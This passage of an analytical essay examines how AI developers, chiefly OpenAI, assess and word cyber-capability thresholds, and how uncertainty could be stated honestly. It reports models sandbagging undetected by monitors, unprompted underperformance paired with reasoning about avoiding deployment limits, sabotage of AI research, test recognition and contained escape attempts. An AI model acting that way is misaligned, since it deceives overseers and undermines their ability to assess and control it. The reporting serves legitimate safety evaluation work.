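| Not reached | GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 (High) | The model fell short on at least one of three tests | Released it without activating the High safeguards |
| Treated as reached, as a precaution | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 (High) | The model passed all three tests, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient | Released it with the High safeguards |
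| Cannot be ruled out | Astra, 7 August 2026 (Critical) | A few days of preliminary evaluations and expert assessments | Paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls |
| Reached | Astra, 1 September 2026 (Critical) | Benchmarks, and working attacks on previously unknown flaws | Released it two days later, with limits on its most advanced cyber capabilities |

### How OpenAI judged the High threshold

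In November 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but below its High threshold, which it expected models to cross soon. A month later, it used nearly the same words for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the reasoning behind these assessments. A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model.

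OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. It studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose one test for each skill, and a model had to pass all three to count as High.

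This inability argument assumes that the model has to supply all three skills itself. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, which a patient human operator could partly make up for. OpenAI could reply that needing such an operator leaves a bottleneck in place. But in an earlier post, OpenAI described High more broadly, to include models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, which a model could do without automating everything.

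GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability but could not rule it out. Chief executive Sam Altman was less careful, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). This would have led his readers to think that OpenAI had confirmed the capability.

GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex differed modestly in testing. They scored about the same on professional-level CTFs, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% to GPT-5.2-Codex's 87% on a benchmark of web application flaws. The larger gap was in OpenAI's simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. The newer model gained five scenarios and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time.

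The newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex, didn't clearly do better in Irregular's outside tests either. OpenAI reports that it averaged 86% on network attacks, 72% on vulnerability research and 53% on evasion. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not rated High, averaged 100%, 80% and 53%. Irregular used different agent software for the two models, which may explain some of the gap. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of Irregular's long, multi-stage scenarios.

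The records of individual runs were more persuasive. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex worked out how to attack a modified program without the hints that earlier models had needed. In two scenarios, it also found unintended weaknesses in the test environment, which OpenAI described separately as evidence of realistic skill. A precautionary rating was sensible because the evidence was mixed. The same evidence makes the earlier "not reached" verdicts seem less certain, particularly the one for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

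The rating committed OpenAI to training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, acting against suspicious accounts, and checking the identity of frequent users of high-risk functions. Other logged-in users had the advanced capabilities by default.

### From "cannot rule out" to "reached" in 25 days

OpenAI announced its doubt about Astra unusually quickly. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it said it had reached its conclusion the night before. It promised isolated test environments, stronger protection of the model's weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

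The wording had changed slightly by 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Readers could not tell whether the evidence had grown stronger or OpenAI had reworded the same judgement.

The precautions used more computing power and delayed training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the wider monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power of the model use it covered. OpenAI expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious violation was false. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI took some of these measures in response to the Hugging Face break-in, so they can't all be attributed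 to a "cannot rule out" verdict.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the strongest evidence for the September verdict, which came from tests supervised by OpenAI's own experts. The experts gave Astra a goal and watched for safety, but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra produced a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also produced a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. On a separate set of 22 targets, 21 of which involved previously unknown flaws, Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 1.

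Even the "reached" verdict required some judgement. One version of the Critical threshold calls for exploits of every severity in "many" hardened critical systems, but these expert-led tests covered only one browser and one operating system. Irregular found further unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no success against fully hardened targets. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges. Those seven failures are weak counterevidence because, if each challenge counts as one observation, the upper bound on Astra's success rate at that level is still 35%. The difficulty grades were also imperfect, since Irregular found that Astra did better on Hard challenges (39%) than on Medium ones (30%).

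Once OpenAI accepted that Astra had the capability, its safety argument depended on safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had already restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. The ratings delayed some training and parts of the release, but they mainly changed the conditions under which OpenAI would continue.

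### What "cannot rule out" leaves unsaid

"Cannot rule out" is an accurate phrase when a test can only show that a model lacks something it would need. Passing such a test removes a reason for thinking the model safe but doesn't prove it dangerous. Developers who use the phrase can also act before they have proof. OpenAI activated the full High safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex on this basis, and tightened its controls on Astra more than three weeks before it was ready to call the model Critical.

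"Cannot rule out" fits almost any probability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has reached a threshold, and the model then passes every preliminary test. A model that had reached the threshold would pass them all 95% of the time. If a weaker model would pass them all 30% of the time, the chance that this model has reached the threshold rises to about 44%. If a weaker model would do so only 5% of the time, the chance rises to about 83%. A developer in either case could truthfully say that it cannot rule the capability out, and so could one that had not tested its model at all.

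The statement is also hard to disprove, so a developer has little pressure to revisit it. OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra in 25 days, but in September, seven months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, it still described that model as the first it had "treated as" High. A developer that uses the phrase often may be cautious, or may have stopped investigating.

The missing probability may not matter much for choosing safeguards, because OpenAI applies the same protections whether the chance is 10% or 90%. It matters more to people outside the company. A hospital deciding whether to replace old systems this year, or a regulator comparing two developers, would decide differently at 10% than at 90%.

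### What the two system cards disclose

The next table compares the cyber parts of the two OpenAI system cards. Both are fairly informative about how the company ran its tests, but less so about what the results mean statistically.

| Item | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 16 for each CTF task and simulated network, 3 for each web task | Five for each task on one exploit benchmark, up to four on a reverse engineering test, not stated for some others |
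| Elicitation | Standard hacking tools, with compression of earlier work | Varied prompts and agent software, with up to 64 helper agents in the expert-led tests |
| Budget | Up to 1,000 rounds of interaction in Irregular's tests | Results by number of tokens for several tests, hours for the expert-led ones |
| Human baseline | None | None |
| Error bars | None in the text | None in the text |
| Outside tests | Irregular | Irregular |
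| Known limits | Listed for each benchmark | Possible memorized answers, and a warning that results are a lower bound |

In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, a "pass" on a simulated network means at least one success in 16 trials, so a model that succeeded once gets the same result as one that succeeded every time. A "fail" means 16 failures, which still leave an upper bound of 17% on the success rate.

OpenAI also reports a combined pass rate of 47% (7 of 15 scenarios) for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but four of those scenarios have no result for that model. It passed 64% of the other 11. An inability claim should not count missing results as failures, because that makes a model look weaker than the tests showed. OpenAI also writes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved a scenario that GPT-5.3-Codex failed, but its table lists that pass under GPT-5.2-Codex instead. Fixing these problems would not have changed the verdict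 on GPT-5.3-Codex, but outside reviewers might have caught both.

OpenAI's biology tests match the cyber template much more closely. OpenAI compares Astra's scores with those of 36 virologists on one test, 19 scientists on another and 12 on a third. It also counts refusals as successes, to avoid mistaking an unwilling model for an incapable one. On one test, this adjustment raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, moving it past the expert baseline of 80%. Without human baselines for cyber, readers cannot compare either model with the template's apprentice.

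OpenAI could also close a gap in how it reports statistical uncertainty. Its document gives 95% confidence intervals for some of Astra's results on resisting misuse, but none in the text of the cyber results.

By September, OpenAI had retired two of the three tests behind the February verdict, the CTF set and the web benchmark, because models had become too good at them. Readers therefore could not follow one series of scores from "not reached" to "reached". OpenAI had also found that the public grader for another benchmark, on finding flaws in browser software, did not reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI was right to improve the grading, but older scores on that benchmark are no longer directly comparable.

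### Floors used as ceilings

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that in December 2026 AISI called its results for the two Astra models on Zero Energy a "conservative estimate", to be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI believed the models' true capabilities were probably higher, partly because it had seen them do original security research on their own, which it had not seen before.

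"Conservative" can mislead here, because a conservative estimate in an inability claim is a high one. AISI's floor also applies only to its test conditions, which had no human defenders and no safeguards on the models, so the models might succeed less often against a real company with a good security team.

Lower bounds cause the most trouble when a developer concludes that a model has not reached a capability level. In the Astra system card, OpenAI warns that all its capability evaluations are lower bounds. Astra scored below the Critical marks on four biology tests, and OpenAI concludes that it does not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. That conclusion needs a further argument that better elicitation would not close the gap, and the size of the gap matters a great deal. Astra scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600 on one of these tests, and 0.45 against 0.75 on another. The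 second result supports the conclusion better, provided the two scales are roughly comparable.

Sandbagging weakens such verdicts further. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and avoid detection, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. A clean monitoring record is therefore limited evidence that a low score reflects a model's real ability, even though OpenAI found Astra better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

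Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had already found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on biology and chemistry questions without being told to, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding limits on its deployment. Apollo also found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, and said that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on inability.

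OpenAI also rated the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical in cyber. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found more signs that the model could recognise tests. Thezvi worried about test recognition and sandbagging in the biology results, where the model remained below Critical. A model can hide a capability by holding back but cannot fake a working exploit, so this worry applies much less to the cyber rating.

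### Other developers and the European code

Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but said it could not clearly rule this out. Its policy at the time set no formal threshold for cyber capability, so Anthropic could report cyber test results without having to make a similar judgment.

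Google DeepMind adds a warning level, called an "alert threshold", below its critical capability level. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber, but judged that it had not reached the critical level. Readers learn from this that the model is close to the critical level, which "not reached" alone would not show. The alert threshold works as a safety margin if the gap between the two levels is large enough to cover weak elicitation and later improvements.

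Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to account for capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The developers' evaluations should also match the elicitation that people misusing the model could realistically achieve.

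Signatories also send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The report must justify the decision to proceed, describe the safety margin, and give the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These requirements cover much of what the OpenAI system cards leave out. But the public may see only a summary, so the code could inform regulators without helping outside researchers much.

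In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit the European code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases that involve models getting around oversight. Astra went from "cannot rule out" to "reached" before its release, so a reporting duty that began with external deployment would not have covered the period when OpenAI was least sure what the model could do.

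### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed starting the argument much earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It offered initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation, and said it was working on a formal framework.

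Other developers had already mentioned the idea. In 2024, the AI Security Institute noted that Anthropic's sketch of its policy for more capable models included "affirmative cases", and that one of Google DeepMind's deployment levels called for a safety case tested by a red team. Those plans mostly concerned models that didn't exist yet, whereas OpenAI was writing about training already under way.

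OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company had introduced by 18 November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it is not yet sure how the model will behave. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own behaviour. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI gradually moves from a control argument to a trustworthiness argument. Neither argument depends on the model being incapable of cyberattacks.

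Some evidence still comes from models' failed attempts. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break out of their isolated environments, and uses the results to judge whether containment holds. As with a failed cyber test, a failed escape may mean that the models had too few attempts or too small a budget, or that they were sandbagging.

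## How can a developer state the remaining uncertainty honestly?

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have struggled for decades with wording as vague as "cannot rule out". Both now have written rules for stating how likely something is and how well supported the judgement is. A developer could borrow much from these rules, although neither group has found them easy to apply.

### Likelihood and confidence in two other fields

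ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) governs how American intelligence agencies write their analysis. To describe how likely an event is, analysts must choose one of seven levels, each with a percentage range. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "very unlikely" 5–20% and "almost no chance" 1–5%. They may also state their confidence in the judgement, based on the quality of the sources and reasoning. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

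The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, similarly separates likelihood from confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules. Likelihood is a probability, while confidence is stated in words and depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree, according to SCNAT's *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC*. Asking about agreement would suit an inability claim because it would prompt the developer to say whether outside evaluators had reached the same result with their own methods.

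The two bodies define the same words differently.

| Chance of the event | ODNI's term | The IPCC's narrowest term |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Unlikely | About as likely as not |
| 15% | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 3% | Almost no chance | Extremely unlikely |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | Exceptionally unlikely |

A developer who writes "unlikely" without a number could therefore mean 40% or 15%. The American scale has no term for anything below 1%, and the IPCC's lowest term covers everything from 0% to 1%. Neither scale can express a safety objective such as one in ten million per year, so a claim about rare disasters needs a number.

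Readers don't reliably follow the definitions either. Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, wrote in 1964 about colleagues who had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" in an estimate. When he asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues later found that people reading sentences from IPCC reports tended to interpret the likelihood terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the sentences included the numbers. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of IPCC authors, whose own interpretations only partly matched the guidance. These authors gave wider probability ranges when a likelihood term came with "medium confidence" than when it came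 with "high confidence".

Confidence levels have caused even more trouble. A 2019 critique, released by National Intelligence University (2024), found that the American directive had never defined them. Agencies used different criteria, senior readers were confused, and most analysts appeared to settle on "moderate". Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes similar criticism of the IPCC's framework: that IPCC authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

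The critique also argues that likelihood and confidence are "separate but not separable". An analyst can plausibly say that one country will probably invade another and report moderate confidence in that judgment. But it makes little sense to call the invasion almost certain with low confidence, because an extreme probability already implies strong evidence. A developer makes the same mistake if it says there is almost no chance that a model could help an attacker and then lists serious weaknesses in its tests. It could still defend a very low probability with other evidence, such as that much stronger models had also failed.

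The developer should therefore print percentages next to confidence terms such as "low", and give the reason for each confidence level. "Low confidence, because we tested only one network" is informative even to a reader who doesn't know how "low" is defined.

ODNI has other rules worth copying. Analysts must state any assumption the argument depends on and say what follows if that assumption is wrong. They should also name signs that would change their judgement, and explain how the judgement differs from their previous one. The last rule would have helped readers in August 2026, when OpenAI reworded its verdict on Astra.

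### What reporting standards ask for

Besides rules about wording, a developer needs guidance on which facts to disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, provides this in 28 criteria. They cover the type of attacker, the elicitation methods, the resource limits and the safeguards that were active. They also cover which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous capability, and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test.

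In one of its invented examples, novices with a science education score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is easier than real laboratory work. A model score below 60% is strong evidence against expert-level skill, while a higher score only means that more testing is needed. A cyber developer could set a similar threshold for ruling out a dangerous capability, provided the test is easier than the attack.

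The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a poor test by describing it fully. This limit is reasonable, since readers can criticise a poor test only if they know how it worked, but a high score isn't evidence of safety.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions. The last two are among the things a reader most needs to judge an inability claim. These reports were among the most detailed of their time,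 so other developers probably disclosed less. The three reviewers had helped write the standard and the grading involved some judgement, but they invited the companies to dispute their assessments.

One of their examples shows how the choice of test format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using an easier format in which the model picks a single answer. When the test's makers later used their recommended format, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but not how that might affect the comparison.

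According to its writers, the standard should be relatively easy to extend to cybersecurity, but nobody seems to have published a cyber version. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) asks that the design, scoring and difficulty of cyber evaluations be clear and ideally open to inspection, but this is a principle rather than a checklist. Two general proposals could fill part of the gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026) includes a draft checklist for reporting elicitation that developers can add to other standards, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has categories for elicitation, human baselines and statistical uncertainty. A cyber version would also need to cover details that rarely arise in question-and-answer tests, such as whether the simulated network had defenders and where the model started in the network.

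### The parts of an honest claim

An honest cyber inability claim has nine parts, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* already covers about half of them well.

| Part | What the developer states | Coverage in *STREAM (ChemBio)* |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and harm | The attacker's skill, money and time, the target, the damage, and what the claim leaves out | Good |
| Conditions and date | The exact model version, the safeguards, the test environment, and when the tests took place | Good on version and safeguards |
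| Elicitation | The methods tried, the methods not tried, and the budget | Good |
| Chance variation | The number of runs, and an interval or bound | Good |
| Direction of errors | Whether each known flaw makes the model look stronger or weaker than it is | Asks for major limitations, but not their direction |
| Bare assumptions | Anything the argument needs but has no evidence for | No separate item |
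| Residual doubts | The doubts that remain, and who accepted them | Asks about disagreements and how the developer handled them |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Results or events that would overturn the claim | Good |
| Expiry | The date on which the claim lapses | Asks for a forecast, but no expiry date |

Whether a test overstates or understates the model's danger depends on the attack described in the claim. If the claim concerns companies without a security team, a test network without defenders is accurate. If it concerns a well-defended bank, the same network overstates the danger. When some errors overstate the danger and others understate it, the developer should list both and not assume that they cancel.

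The developer should name the person or role that accepted the residual doubts. Readers of a sentence such as "the remaining risk was considered acceptable" can't tell who made that judgment, or whether that person had the authority to delay the release.

The grounds for withdrawing a claim have to be events that could happen and that somebody would notice. A failed prediction about a test is much more useful than "We will reconsider if the model causes a catastrophe", because a catastrophe comes too late and investigators may never link it to the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives full credit only if the developer also says whether it registered such conditions beforehand, publicly or with a credible outsider.

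The standard's forecast covers the next three to six months of improvements in elicitation, or 12 to 24 months if the developer will publish the weights. A developer can use this forecast to set the expiry date.

### A misleading sentence about Model M, rewritten

Suppose the fictional Model M failed all 20 runs on one simulated company network, and its developer announced, "M poses no significant cyber risk."

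Nobody can check this sentence, because it doesn't define "significant". Barrett and colleagues suggest defining such terms with a probability and an amount of harm, for instance more than an X% chance of losses above $Y billion. The sentence also covers every attacker and every kind of attack, although the developer tested only one attack on one network. It presents 20 failures as a certainty and omits both the date and the number of runs.

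With some invented details about the tests, an honest version might read as follows.

> This claim covers the threat that a person with $1,000, several weeks and no cybersecurity training uses Model M (version 1.0) to take over the network of a small company that has no security team. It does not cover skilled attackers, other kinds of attack or fine-tuned copies of the model. On 1–4 December 2026, we ran the model by itself 20 times on one simulated network, with its safeguards off. It failed every time, and its best run completed 9 of the attack's 30 steps. Each run could use 50 million tokens, which cost about $10. We tried three prompts and two sets of agent software, but no fine-tuning. If the runs were independent, the success rate on this network could still be as high as 14% (one-sided 95% bound), and this attacker could afford about 100 runs. Starting inside the network made the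 attack easier than a real one, but having no internet access or human help made it harder, and we do not know which effect is larger. We assume, without evidence, that this network is typical of small companies and that the model was not underperforming on purpose. We think it unlikely (20–45%) that such a person could succeed with this model before the claim expires. We have low confidence in that estimate because we tested only one network. Seven reviewers, two of them from outside the company, gave estimates from 10% to 60%. The main remaining doubt is that better agent software might let the model finish the attack. Our chief executive accepted this doubt on 10 December. We will withdraw the claim if anyone gets the model to complete 20 of the 30 steps, or if an untrained person takes over a comparable network with its help. The claim expires on 1 April 2027 unless we repeat the tests.

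If every success rate had seemed equally likely before the test, the 20 failures alone would imply a 100/121, or about 83%, chance of at least one success in 100 further runs. The reviewers' lower estimate of 20–45% must therefore rest mostly on how far the model was from finishing. A reader who thinks a human helper could get the model through the other 21 steps has a specific reason to dispute that estimate.

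The honest version rightly sounds much worse than the original sentence, because a risk that might be as high as 45% is hard to call insignificant. The developer would need better evidence or additional safeguards. It could gather evidence by testing the model on more networks and by giving some untrained people access to it. If the new results were reassuring, the developer could make a stronger, shorter claim.

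### What to put in front of an executive

The person who approves a release may have little technical background and only a few minutes. Barrett and colleagues recommend a simple diagram that separately rates four things: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and the confidence in numbers. Agreement here means that people with different incentives, such as regulators, have reviewed the case. They would add a short text and also suggest a curve of possible losses, though they could not produce one from their own analysis.

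In their illustration, the numerical confidence is low even though the other ratings may be good, and they expect the executive to ask why. For Model M, the evidence would rate poorly because it comes from one network, and the agreement would be modest because the reviewers' estimates were far apart. A single overall score would hide both facts, and it would also be difficult to calculate.

Barrett and colleagues also advise describing a risk by the chance that the harm will happen. Patients are more willing to take a drug when told that 90% of people have no side effects than when told that 10% do. "M could succeed in up to 14% of attempts" is therefore safer wording than "M fails at least 86% of the time". Either wording can sway the reader, so giving both is also reasonable.

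They want communicators to test such summaries in randomised trials with the intended audience, and to exclude the summaries' writers from the feedback rounds. A developer without time for a trial could at least ask a few executives to read the summary and then say which attackers it covers and when it expires. If they answer that the model is safe from hackers, the developer needs to rewrite the summary.

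The evaluator can also sign what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement. In Barrett and colleagues' version, the evaluator explains why the judgement is sound, whether the evidence is sufficient, which doubts they explored, and what evidence could disprove the claim. In 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed that executives, when recording their own understanding, also note any unease they can't yet explain, as a prompt to look for a defeater that nobody has written down. They worry that AI-generated documents may look coherent even if nobody understands the argument. A signature alone doesn't solve this, since an executive can also sign a statement written by AI.

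### Objections, and what outside checks can do about them

A developer could be too cautious to be useful, listing so many doubts that it never commits itself to anything. ODNI warns analysts against avoiding difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, and asks them to put the main message first. Publishing predictions also helps, because it commits the developer to claims that others can check. If the developer of Model M predicts that no outside team will get past step 20 by April, and a team does so in February, everyone can see that the prediction was wrong.

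A record of predictions builds up slowly, however. Suppose a developer publishes ten claims, gives each a 5% chance of being overturned, and all ten survive. If the true chance were 20%, all ten would still survive about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Predictions about test results can also be accurate even if the assumed link between those tests and real attacks is wrong. Outside challengers can question that link, but they may have no better evidence about it than the developer does.

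The opposite complaint is that the percentages are too precise. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments says that only a tiny share used the official scale, and argues that people can give a general range but can't forecast human behaviour to the nearest few points. This is one practitioner's experience, but the point about precision seems right and is a reason to use wide ranges, such as "unlikely (20–45%)", which already spans 25 points. Leaving out the numbers wouldn't remove the problem, since "low risk" also sounds like a measurement.

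Outside challengers can expose false precision by giving their own estimates before they see the developer's. If the estimates range from 10% to 60%, readers will know not to rely on the midpoint. But close agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because everyone may have relied on the same test results and assumptions.

Publishing elicitation methods and records of individual runs could also help attackers, because they might show how to carry out an attack. Most parts of the claim carry little danger, including the number of runs, the statistical bound, the expiry date and the name of the person who accepted the risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets developers leave the risky details out of the public report if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the report what it has seen.

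A confidential annex of this kind lets experts criticize the details without making them public, but the public and other researchers still can't check the result. The developer also decides what counts as sensitive, so it could use the annex to hide an embarrassing result. The independent body should therefore confirm that the omissions were justified and that the public summary fairly represents the whole.

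Competitive pressure is harder to answer. A company that publishes "unlikely (20–45%)" may lose customers to one that publishes "no significant risk" on the same evidence, and outside challengers can do little about this if only the candid company invites them. A shared standard would help by making it obvious what the competitor's statement leaves out. Disclosure was uneven even among the three companies that Reed and colleagues studied. On the virology test, all three could have reported both confidence intervals and a human baseline without revealing trade secrets, but Google DeepMind omitted the baseline, and OpenAI and Anthropic omitted the intervals.

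Pressure also leaves staff less time to think about the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how long their staff had to consider the results before release, because in some past cases it was only hours or days. Publishing that figure would embarrass a company that rushed, but only a rule that applies to every developer, or an executive willing to delay the release, would give staff more time.

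The last objection is that developers judge their own case. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug was taken off the market. The conflict of interest can affect even an honest developer, because people who want to release a model will accept reassuring evidence more easily. Registering the conditions for withdrawal in advance prevents the developer from changing them later. The developer could still choose conditions that are very unlikely to be met, so outsiders should review them before testing starts.

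Outside challengers are the most direct remedy. They can spot tasks chosen for convenience, attackers the developer left out and assumptions that lack evidence, and they can run the model with their own tools. Their independence is limited if the developer selects them, pays them, controls their access or can stop them from publishing. They may also miss whatever the whole field misses. At a minimum, the developer should publish their disagreements. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example in which three of eight safety staff dispute the risk rating, an outside panel upholds it by two votes to one, and the report explains the dissenters' reasons. The company keeps its rating but agrees to test again sooner. Readers of such a report could weigh the dissenters' reasons, but the challengers would still have no power to stop the release.
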